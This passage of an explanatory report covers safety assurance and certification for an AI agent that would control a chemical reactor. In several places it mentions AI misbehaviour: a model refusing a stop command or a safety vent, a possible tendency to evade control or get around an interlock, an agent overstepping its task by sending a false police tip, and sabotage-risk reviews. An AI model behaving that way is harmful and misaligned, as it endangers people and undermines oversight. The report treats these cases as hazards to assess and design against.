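For example, the pressure trip's logic solver runs a short program. According to the hazard analysis, the trip must act when the pressure reaches a limit. The developers write this as a software requirement, link it to the lines of code that compare the pressure with the limit, and link that code to its tests. As in aviation, reviewers can follow these links in both directions to find missing functions and unexplained code, such as a forgotten maintenance mode.

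Other records document how the developers worked. Developers follow coding rules that ban error-prone constructions, have colleagues review the design, and record which parts of the program the tests ran. They also justify their trust in tools such as the compiler, because a faulty compiler can turn correct code into a faulty program. After a change, they work out what else it could affect and retest those parts.

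These requirements become stricter as the SIL rises. According to IEC's list of changes, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on software support tools and on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change).

### Does careful development lead to fewer failures?

Engineers disagree about how much they can infer about failure rates from these records, even for ordinary software. Those who find the records informative point to experience, such as the good track record of conventional aircraft software. The development and checking methods could also plausibly prevent failures, since a review can find a missing requirement before the equipment enters service.

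Critics such as Adler and Klaes object that the standards do not state how effective their methods are. The failure limit for SIL 3 is ten times lower than for SIL 2, but nothing in the standard shows that the extra methods make failures ten times rarer. The good record may also have other causes, such as the simplicity of many safety programs. Careful work in later stages also cannot correct a wrong requirement, and specification mistakes were the most common cause in the British study of 34 incidents.

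The critics are right that development records do not justify a particular number, but the records can rule out specific mistakes. For example, if a report shows that the tests ran every branch of a program, no branch is completely untested. A method is therefore worth keeping for an agent if it still rules out some kind of mistake.

### The 4+1 principles

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, describes five core principles that software safety standards share across industries. Engineers call them the 4+1 principles because four are about the software and one is about confidence.

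| Principle | Pressure trip | Gap for an agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define requirements that address the software's part in each hazard | Act at the pressure limit | Engineers can list dangerous commands but not every message that might lead to one |
| 2. Preserve the intent of the requirements throughout the design | The limit becomes a number in the code | No identifiable part of the model contains the rule "never feed while the stirrer is stopped" |
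| 3. Show that the software meets the requirements | Test readings on both sides of the limit | Tests sample the possible situations, and the model's structure does not show what happens in the others |
| 4. Find and control hazardous behaviour that the design introduces | Check that a timer cannot freeze the program | The model may have learned behaviour that nobody asked for |
| +1. Match the confidence to the risk | Apply stricter methods at higher SILs | No accepted set of methods gives more confidence at SIL 3 than at SIL 2 |

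The gaps at the second and fourth principles make it hard to fix one problem at a time. Engineers can usually add a protective routine to a conventional program and test it separately. In a trained model, examples added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles others, according to the text of TR 5469 reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which further training on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, had unintended effects. If the reactor's owner retrained a model on the plant's batch records, they would therefore have to repeat all the safety tests, including those unrelated to the new data.

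### Which software methods still work for a neural network

An annex to TR 5469 comments on how each of the software methods in IEC 61508 applies to AI. The annex formally covers only class I technology, so a method marked "applicable" may not be enough for a class III model. But many of the comments distinguish between the trained model and the software libraries that do a network's arithmetic, which helps to sort the methods.

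| Software method | Use for a trained network | Reason or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of inputs, outputs and interfaces | Applies as written | Testers do not need to see inside the model |
| Response-time tests | Applies as written | A late answer is dangerous whatever produced it |
| Version control and regression tests | Applies as written | Developers must also control versions of the data and learned numbers |
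| A written requirement for each behaviour | Needs a substitute | Requirements for the data and for measured performance |
| Limits on module size | Needs a substitute | Limits on the number of nodes, layers or connections |
| Certified development tools | Needs a substitute | A certified program to run the finished model, since training tools are usually uncertified |
| Formal proof of the whole program | Needs a substitute | Proofs about small networks or limited changes to an input |
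| Coding rules | Loses its meaning | Learned numbers contain no programming constructions to ban |
| Structural code coverage | Loses its meaning | One input can run nearly all the code |

The annex marks almost every kind of traceability as applicable, even though a trained model's behaviour does not trace to individual requirements. Developers can still trace each requirement to its tests, but not through the model. Even then, they need specific tests, such as images of people in wheelchairs for a requirement to detect every pedestrian.

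Code coverage is easy to measure for a neural network but reveals little about it. Suppose a conventional program for the trip has one branch for normal pressure, one for high pressure and one for maintenance. If the tests never run the maintenance branch, the coverage report shows the omission. A neural network typically has no such branches, because it performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input. Its coverage report would look the same if random numbers replaced its learned weights. The annex still accepts code coverage for the libraries and for the code that describes the model, but warns that it is less expressive than for conventional software.

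A better substitute is to measure coverage of the situations the model may face. For example, the developers might describe each test of the reactor's agent by four factors, which are the state of the stirrer, the state of the cooling, the accuracy of the maintenance log and the clarity of the operator's message. If each factor has three possible values, there are 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different factors, and 27 can cover every triple. TR 5469 suggests covering pairs for medium-level requirements. For the highest level, it suggests setting a standard for each risk, such as pairs or triples.

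Covering every pair of conditions is not enough if an accident needs three at once. The nine tests would include only a third of the possible groups of three, so they could easily miss a stopped stirrer combined with a wrong log entry and an ambiguous message. The measure also does not account for any condition the developers left out of the description.

### Auditing the data and the training

If training data partly replace the specification, someone has to review them as carefully as a specification. The developers check that the data include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis, with enough variation in each. They also audit the labels, which give the model the correct answers. In an example in TR 5469, two people independently mark the road lanes in each image, and a third person marks a random 10% of the images again.

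Engineers can analyse the training process much as they analyse hardware. A fault model describes how each element could go wrong, in terms simple enough to check systematically. In machine learning, the elements include the datasets, the model, the learning process and the links between training and the rest of the safety work.

Suppose the plant trained a small network to estimate how much unreacted ingredient is in the vessel. For each step in building it, the engineers would ask what could go wrong and how they would notice. All the records might come from summer, when the cooling water is warm. A badly calibrated instrument might have supplied the labels. The same batch might appear in both the training and the test data, so the network could score well by memorizing it. Engineers can look for each of these mistakes before the network controls anything. Unlike a hardware analysis, the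 worksheet has no established failure rates to add up.

Robustness tests check whether small changes in the input alter the output. Formal verification can prove that no change within a stated range does so. For the small network, a proof might cover every error of up to 1% in the instrument readings.

Such proofs require too much computation for many networks in industrial use, and small mathematical changes may not correspond to anything that happens in practice. The idea of a small change is even unreliable for language, because adding the word "not" to an operator's message barely changes the text but should reverse the agent's action.

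### Following a stop sign through AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines many of these substitutes into one method, developed at the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages with an invented example, a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car.

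1. **Scope.** A missed sign could cause a collision. Engineers consider how far the car needs to stop and how many camera frames it will have. They require the network to detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into a score of at least 0.90 for mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network must keep this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
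3. **Data.** The images must resemble those from the car's camera, show British road signs and include every realistic combination of the conditions. The images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones.
4. **Learning.** The developers record the reasons for their choices. From the candidates that meet the requirements, they select the network with the best balance between missed and false signs.
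5. **Verification.** Testers use images that had no part in development, including unusually difficult ones. The score falls below 0.90 when fog exceeds 0.5 on the testers' scale, so the team has to show that normal operation will not involve thicker fog.
6. **Deployment.** The car's computer stores the learned numbers less precisely than the development computer. The team therefore repeats the tests on the car's hardware.

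An assessor can trace the missed-sign hazard to a test result without understanding each learned parameter. The translation in the second stage is the weakest step, because a combined score of 0.90 does not by itself mean that the network detects signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the threshold but list the choice of precise safety measures as an open question.

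If testers pool the frames from many signs, a network could reach 95% while missing one sign in twenty completely, so the assessor should ask for the result for each sign. The example also permits false detections in just under 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that could mean almost 18 false stop signs a minute, so the car's decision software must not brake after only one detection.

The third stage is also demanding because the six conditions have 1,728 possible combinations. Even after excluding the unrealistic ones, the team may need a very large set of images.

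*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) independently applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system in a simulator. The system was restricted to a minimal set of operating conditions, but the safety case built from the method's 34 kinds of evidence was still large. The paper also reported that simulated images were especially limited as examples of non-pedestrians. A simulator for the reactor's agent could have the same weakness if it generated only relevant messages, because real operators also write about shift changes and broken lockers.

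AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, but a medical team has applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. The reactor's agent also chooses amounts and timings, so its developers would need similar help from chemists and operators. However, Paterson and colleagues state that their work is not primarily about language models.

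### What the reactor's integrator can supply

The firm that builds the reactor's agent, called the integrator, connects a general-purpose model from an AI company to the plant's control system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety work, which considers the model apart from any one application, from downstream work, which considers a system where it is used. The integrator does the downstream work but cannot control the model's training or training data.

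The table sorts the evidence for the rule that the agent must not start the feed unless the stirrer is turning.

| Evidence | Who can supply it | What it would show about the stirrer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Integrator, with the plant | Why the rule exists and when it applies |
| Written instructions to the agent | Integrator | That the agent received the rule |
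| Tools and permissions | Integrator | Which valves the agent can operate |
| Logs | Integrator | What the agent read and ordered |
| Regression tests | Integrator | Whether a change made the agent break the rule in known situations |
| Training data and data audits | Model's developer | Whether the model learned from faulty or conflicting procedures |
| Records of the training process | Model's developer | How training shaped the way the model follows instructions |
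| Full internal test results | Model's developer | Known failures to follow instructions |
| A trace from the rule to the learned numbers | Nobody yet | How the model represents and applies the rule |
| Proof for every possible message | Nobody yet | That no wording can make the agent break the rule |

Permissions are the integrator's best evidence, because conventional software can enforce them. Written instructions are much weaker evidence, because a language model may misread or disregard them, whereas the program in the trip has to execute its code. ISO/PAS 8800 lists "value specification" among its methods for aligning an AI system with human intentions, and Feakins and colleagues say that for a language model, this means written instructions. They consider the method unproven in safety-critical settings until someone tests it in context.

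Their own experiment ran such a test on Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. It gave 30 standard requests to four models released by early 2026. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, which is far too slow for steering. The test was too small to estimate how often such failures would happen on the road.

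A similar refusal could be dangerous in the reactor. If the model had been trained not to help release hazardous gases, it might refuse to open a vent that would prevent an explosion. The integrator could find this refusal in a test and change the instructions, but could not inspect or correct the training that caused it. The pressure trip would still open its own vent even if the model refused.

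If the integrator keeps rewriting the instructions until the agent passes a fixed set of regression tests, the agent may have improved only on those tests. A second set, which the people writing the instructions never see, gives a fairer check. The tests should also be private, because AMLAS requires verification data that had no influence on training, and an integrator cannot show that a published test was absent from a model's training text.

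The integrator could negotiate access to the developer's records, perhaps for the assessor alone. Even full access would not allow the kind of audit that works for stop signs. Reading a trillion words of training text at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take a person about 7,600 years. Software could search for known bad procedures, but nobody could write a complete list of what to look for.

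If the model's weights were downloadable, the integrator could freeze the version, verify that the files had not changed and run tests that need access to the model's internals. But the training data and the records of the training process might still be unavailable.

The new edition of IEC 61508 also extends its requirements on reusing existing software to the two highest levels of systematic capability, SC 3 and SC 4. A stable program with a clear specification is a much better candidate for such reuse than a bought-in model that has no complete specification and that its supplier replaces every few months.

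Guidance from the University of York warns that using generative AI for direct control could be extremely dangerous, because "we have almost none of the guarantees" that safety-critical software depends on. It calls for laboratory research, cross-industry standards and specialised safety analysis before generative AI is used this way. The warning applies most strongly to an agent that is part of the trip system.

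### System cards and model specifications

AI companies publish some upstream evidence in system cards and model specifications. A system card reports a model's abilities, risks and test results, and is usually released with the model. A model specification describes how the company intends its models to behave, for example when two instructions conflict.

A system card can give the integrator useful warnings. If it reports that a model sometimes carries on without mentioning a missing file, the integrator can test what the agent does when a laboratory result is missing. Other results vary in relevance. McDermid and colleagues give two examples of upstream concerns: whether a model could evade human control and whether it might explain how to make a bomb. A tendency to evade control would matter in the reactor, because the agent might look for a way around an interlock. Good results on questions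 about bombs would not be evidence that the agent can control the stirrer safely.

But a card is a summary, and the developer chooses what to include. An assessor would normally want the test cases, the failures, the exact version tested and the reasons for each pass mark. The model may also have been tested with different instructions and tools from those used in the plant. A few paragraphs about the sources of training data cannot replace a data audit.

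A model specification comes closer to the requirements document that a trained model lacks, because testers can compare the model's behaviour with it. But its statements are too general to serve as safety requirements. If a specification required care with actions that the model cannot undo, for example, the integrator would have to decide whether starting the feed is such an action, what care means when the stirrer's sensor has failed, and how many mistakes are acceptable. The integrator could then test the resulting requirement, but the published specification would not show that training had made the model follow it.

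## Assembling the safety case, having it assessed and keeping it valid

By this stage, the reactor's owner has a hazard analysis, a target for the trip, hardware calculations, monitor tests, batch records and development files. The safety case connects them in one argument. A note in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition lets developers use a safety case to show that they have met the standard's requirements. The owner can do this for the trip, but the draft has no requirements for a class III agent, so for the agent the owner has to argue directly that the plant is safe.

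### A safety case for the reactor

The top claim should specify what it covers. For example, the owner might claim that the reactor is acceptably safe when a particular version of the agent makes one product on the existing equipment. Suppose "acceptably safe" means at most 0.0001 deaths a year from all the agent's mistakes, with any remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
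|---|---|---|
| The analysts have found the dangerous commands | STPA worksheets and a list of the agent's permissions | No command or plant state is missing |
| The trip prevents a fatal release when the pressure rises | FMEDA, failure-rate calculation and SIL 3 assessment | The agent cannot close the valve to the trip's transmitters |
| Other safeguards stop dangerous commands that do not raise the pressure | Interlock tests and seeded tests of the monitor | The agent's real errors resemble the seeded ones |
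| The plant stays safe outside its approved conditions | Tests of the switch to conventional control | The control system notices the change of conditions in time |
| These claims stay true in service | Logs, inspections and change records | Staff notice and report the agent's errors |

The weakest claim is the one about commands that do not raise the pressure, because the trip gives no protection against them. Suppose the agent issues two dangerous commands a year and one in twenty of these opens the drain at the wrong time, which is 0.1 times a year. The owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction from an uncertified monitor, which leaves 0.01. If somebody is working under the drain 1% of the time and the hot liquid would kill them, the result is 0.0001 deaths a year. This is the entire limit, so there is no allowance left for a release caused by failure of the trip.

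The earlier calculation for the trip did not reveal this problem because it allocated the whole limit to the trip. Splitting the limit equally would not solve it, because the trip would then need a PFH of 0.0000000057, which is SIL 4, and the drain would still cause twice as many deaths as its share allows.

A conventional interlock that keeps the drain shut while anyone is underneath would work better. With a PFDavg of 0.05, which is SIL 1, it would cut deaths at the drain to 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The trip would then need a PFH of 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, which is still SIL 3. The owner could also have an operator open the drain valve instead of the agent, so that this part of the case no longer depends on the agent's error rate.

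### What SACE and UL 4600 add

The separate claim about unapproved conditions comes from SACE, a method developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into one branch for operation inside a defined operating context and another for operation outside it. An autonomous system can leave that context without anyone having planned it.

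Developers begin by describing in detail what the system may do on its own and under what conditions. For example, if the developers of an office robot list "doors" without specifying the material, they may overlook translucent doors, which a laser sensor cannot detect. Similarly, "stirrer running" is incomplete for the reactor unless the developers state whether this information comes from the speed sensor or the maintenance log.

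They then describe each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. In the reactor, the situation might be the first batch after maintenance, the state might be that the stirrer is disconnected, and the decision might be to open the feed. The owner can take many of these scenarios from the STPA worksheets. The developers then write a safe operating concept, which sets operating limits that would control the hazards, and derive requirements from it for each level of the design.

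They have to show that the system recognises the boundary of the context, hands over control safely when it is outside that boundary, and then keeps the risk as low as it can. Some boundaries are easy to check. If the owner has approved only two suppliers of an ingredient, a conventional program can compare the supplier's code with a list. Others are harder, because no conventional program would recognise every message in which an operator reports a fault that nobody foresaw.

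SACE covers work up to deployment, for a single autonomous system. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody else has already defined "sufficiently safe".

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging safety cases. It first appeared in 2020 and covers driverless vehicles and other autonomous products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. Developers must keep a hazard log, for example, but may use any reasonable method to find the hazards.

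As OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* points out, the standard does not set a pass mark for safety or an acceptable level of risk. An assessor could therefore use it to find gaps in the reactor's safety case, but not to decide whether 0.0001 deaths a year is low enough.

UL 4600 is more helpful after deployment. According to UL Solutions, the third edition (2023) defines safety performance indicators more precisely and adds requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident. A safety performance indicator compares a measurement from service with a limit that the safety case relies on. For the reactor, the measurement could be the number of dangerous commands the monitor blocks in a year.

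### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, has criticised safety cases on similar grounds. Engineers may treat the safety case as paperwork, or write it only after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence the system.

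Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a skilful and careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, and cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without such bias.

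Hawkins proposes that developers challenge each claim as they write it. A challenge may contradict the claim or only remove a reason for believing it. If the reactor's safety case includes the claim that the agent cannot close the valve to the trip's transmitters, a log showing that it once did so proves the claim false. If the list of permissions predates the last software update, the agent may still be unable to close the valve, but the list no longer shows this.

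The developers can answer a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the design or the argument, or adding evidence about a doubtful document. If the answer depends on how people will use the system, they add a claim for the operators to support, or plan to monitor the system in service. They record each challenge and its answer. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can also have allergic reactions to the materials, so the developers add this hazard and a claim about how they control it.

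This is a sensible answer to the criticism that safety cases come too late, but a weaker answer to the criticism that they are biased, because the same people choose the challenges and judge the replies until an independent reviewer sees the case. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified pump, which does not show that it finds more mistakes than an ordinary review. The reactor's owner could also pay a separate team to argue that the reactor is unsafe, which would give that team a good reason to look for hazards like the drain.

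### Who may judge the case

IEC 61508 requires assessments at several stages of a project, by more independent assessors as the SIL rises. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), separate roles and peer review within the company may be enough at the lower levels. At higher levels, assessors are increasingly expected to have separate management or come from outside the developer's organisation. Intertek sells independent assessments for SIL 3 and above, but the reasoning is sound, because an assessor who reports to the project's manager may find it hard to reject the project's work.

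The agent's error rate can therefore affect who may assess the trip. If the agent issues two dangerous commands a year, the trip must meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 2, and an assessor who was independent enough for SIL 2 may not be independent enough for SIL 3.

According to IEC, the third edition contains more detailed requirements on people's competence and new requirements on independence. The 2025 draft sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The reactor's assessors need to understand both safety valves and how language models fail. Few people know both well, so the owner will probably need a team. An independent inspector who has never tested a language model might accept 29 nearly identical seeded errors as 29 separate tests.

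Developers can do much of the preparation themselves. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* offers free assessment templates from the CASS Scheme Association. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL 4600 calls for both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, but the independent assessor may be an employee of the developer. That would be hard to reconcile with what Intertek describes for a SIL 3 trip.

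When the law requires an outside assessment, public authorities also check the assessor. In Denmark, according to Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, the accreditation body DANAK has accredited the institute's certification arm, Dancert, and the Danish Safety Technology Authority has designated it as a notified body. Dancert can examine safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" under the Machinery Regulation. The institute applies this term to any model that generalises from data, even if training ends before sale, which agrees with Intertek's broader reading.

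The institute also sells advice on designing such systems. A developer who buys both services should ask how it separates the advisers from the examiners.

If no law requires an outside assessment, the manufacturer can declare compliance itself, and the buyer then needs to see the evidence.

### What issued certificates cover

Some manufacturers pay for certificates that they do not legally need. Pilz, for example, submitted a safety controller to TÜV SÜD for certification up to SIL 3. The test report and user documents are mandatory parts of the certificate, so a buyer who reads only the front page misses some of its conditions.

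exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) is similarly specific. It covers an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair that detects people near a machine, in one hardware version and one software version. exida rates the sensor as SIL 2 capable and gives it 2,801 detected and 150 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, or 95% diagnostic coverage. The next surveillance audit is due in January 2027.

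The certificate does not mention a neural network. According to All About Industries, Sonair sells the sensor as a layer that sits beneath a robot's AI and independently checks whether the surrounding space is safe. Like the reactor's agent, the robot's AI can then make mistakes, and a certified device protects people from some of them.

The Czech company Invanta appears to have a certified safety function that contains a neural network. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The camera can stop a machine, or keep it from starting, when a person enters a danger zone. TÜV issued the certificate, according to the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník. Brno Region describes Invanta's sensor as a camera with a neural network that distinguishes people from materials, but does not name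 NeuraSafe.

Even the lowest SIL is demanding for a camera. In continuous use, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If people enter the zone ten times in an eight-hour shift, the camera may miss no more than one entry in 125,000, even if its hardware never fails. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about 375,000 varied entries without a miss.

Invanta's announcement gives no error rate for the network, so a buyer should ask for the assessment report and check whether TÜV assessed the network's mistakes or only the hardware and the development process. Either way, the certificate would be a poor precedent for an agent that runs a reactor, because the camera has one narrow task with a clear correct answer.

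In May 2026 Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs, announced the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), SGS TÜV Saar evaluated a component that protects data travelling between a car's sensors, processors and controllers. The component makes no driving decisions, so the certificate does not show that a trained driving model can satisfy ISO/PAS 8800.

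UL Solutions has certified components of a perception system from the driving-software company Helm.ai to ASIL B(D), according to *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*. This means that each component meets ASIL B as one of two independent parts that together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. The certification is for level 2+ systems, in which a driver must still watch the road, and not for the Level 3 system in the headline. Because it applies to "components", it also might not cover the network that recognises pedestrians.

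Sensory Robotics has a 3D vision system that adjusts a robot's movements when people come near. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the system is certified under UL 1740, an American robot safety standard, and validated to performance level d, with 0.000000173 dangerous failures per hour. The article does not state whether the system uses machine learning. If it does, a buyer would need to know whether that rate includes the software's failures to recognise people, because such rates normally cover only random hardware failures.

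In *World innovation*, the driver-assistance company LUIS Technology advertises a "safe" AI camera with start-up checks, dirt detection and protected communication. These features guard against a dirty lens or a corrupted message, but not against the network failing to detect a person in a clear image.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI developers have also begun to let outsiders examine their models and safety arguments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and published its own findings (METR, 2026). For a review of the risks from automated AI research, METR also drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to point out where its conclusions depend on non-public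 evidence.

In a pilot exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is a useful safeguard because readers cannot judge the missing material themselves.

The arrangements became closer later in the year. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

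| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Notified body for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | Anthropic | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | The manufacturer, but it needs the certificate to sell |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The body normally gives its report to the manufacturer |
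| Effect of a negative finding | Public criticism | Public criticism | No lawful sale if the assessment is compulsory |

A notified body therefore has more power than these assessors, but the public usually learns less about the reasons for its decisions. For instance, the manufacturer of a safety radar received a copy of the test report, according to TÜV Italia's *EC type-examination certificate for safety components* (2021), but the buyer sees only a short list of results.

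Access to an AI company still depends largely on the company's consent. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. Anthropic has not explained why, and the decision may not have been entirely its own. By contrast, a manufacturer that denied a notified body access to a self-evolving safety component could not lawfully sell that component in the European Union.

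Assessors at AI companies also ask different questions. A safety case for releasing a general-purpose model would not show how often the model starts the feed while the stirrer is stopped.

### Calls for AI certification

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called for AI certification at a summit in Dublin. Brinsa reports that Hassabis described recent incidents with agents as "early warning shots". Hassabis wants certification to keep up with the technology, be proportionate to the risks and borrow practices from biology and nuclear safety. He also wants an international standards body eventually. Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, asked for a sensible and balanced law on AI safety.

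Brinsa, a consultant, objects that the result would depend on who decides how large the risks are. Anthropic and AISI, for example, disagreed about what the replays of the Mythos 5 attack showed. If a developer can choose the official interpretation, a certificate adds little. The European system for machinery partly addresses this, because a public authority designates the assessors. Those assessors would still need a standard that specifies what to measure in an agent and which result is good enough.

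Work on such standards is at an early stage. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards, which mainly covers security, identity and how agents work together. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, is responsible for TR 5469 and the unfinished TS 22440, which are more relevant to the reactor. The agent's developers could already use UL 4600 as a checklist. But neither TR 5469 nor UL 4600 sets a maximum frequency for an agent's dangerous commands.

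### When to reopen the certificate

TÜV Italia requires the safety radar's manufacturer to report every change it makes or plans, "even if of little importance". A radar manufacturer may change its software only occasionally, whereas the reactor's integrator might edit the agent's instructions every week. The integrator could report every edit, but a full reassessment after each one would be impractical. The owner and the assessor therefore need to agree which evidence each kind of change affects.

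| Event | What comes into doubt | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent's error rate and the monitor's detection rate | Replays, seeded tests and a gradual return to control |
| Edited instructions | Behaviour in the tasks they affect, and possibly in others | Regression tests, including a set the editors have not seen |
| New tool or permission | The list of dangerous commands | Hazard analysis, then tests of the safeguards |
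| New product, ingredient or staffing | The approved operating conditions | Description of the conditions and hazard analysis |
| Accident or dangerous near miss | Any claim that the event contradicts | Investigation before the agent resumes control |

Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a specific combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An incident with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why permissions matter. The model had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which a spam filter caught. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and several other actions, but not submitting a form. The reactor's certificate should therefore list the permitted commands rather than the prohibited ones.

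A certificate can also need reopening when nobody has changed anything. If engineers discover that a supposedly isolated agent can reach the internet, or that it can operate the valve to the trip's transmitters, the old tests don't describe the real system.

To notice such problems, the owner has to collect data while the agent is in service. The UN's road rules specify events that manufacturers must report, and the reactor's owner and assessor could agree on a similar list. It should include every dangerous command, blocked or not, every activation of the trip and every time an operator takes over. Each entry needs to include the agent's version, and the report needs to include the number of batches, because ten errors in 20 batches are much worse than ten in 200.

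The owner can set limits for these counts in advance. If the safety case assumes two dangerous commands a year, an agent with that true rate will issue five or more in only about one year out of 19, so five in a year would be a reasonable point at which to reopen the case. Demands on the trip are rarer but more serious. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous commands, the trip should face 0.2 demands a year, and two or more in the same year would happen by chance only about once in 57 years. The owner should reopen the case immediately after some events, such as a dangerous command of a kind that the hazard analysis missed.

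If every update had to wait for an assessor, known faults would stay in service for longer. The developer and the assessor can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a change plan in advance, which sets out which changes the developer may make alone, how to test them and what results are good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for AI in medical devices. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the supplier specified them at the first assessment.

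For the reactor, the plan might allow new wording in the instructions and minor releases of the same model. Each change would have to pass the replays and a private set of regression tests, and the monitor would have to pass the 174 seeded tests again. The new version would then run beside the old one for a month without controlling the plant. If it issued a dangerous command in any of these tests, the developer would keep the old version and call the assessor. A new tool or a different model would always need the assessor's approval.

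The pass marks have to be in the plan before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, as Brinsa warns, flexible certification could turn into private negotiation. The model's supplier also has to announce changes in advance, or the plant may be running an unapproved version before the owner knows.

The owner can reduce this work by making fewer claims depend on the agent. The target for the trip is the same whether there are two demands a year or 156, so a new model version would not normally change that target. The claim about the drain would need new evidence after every model update, unless the owner has removed the drain valve from the agent's control.
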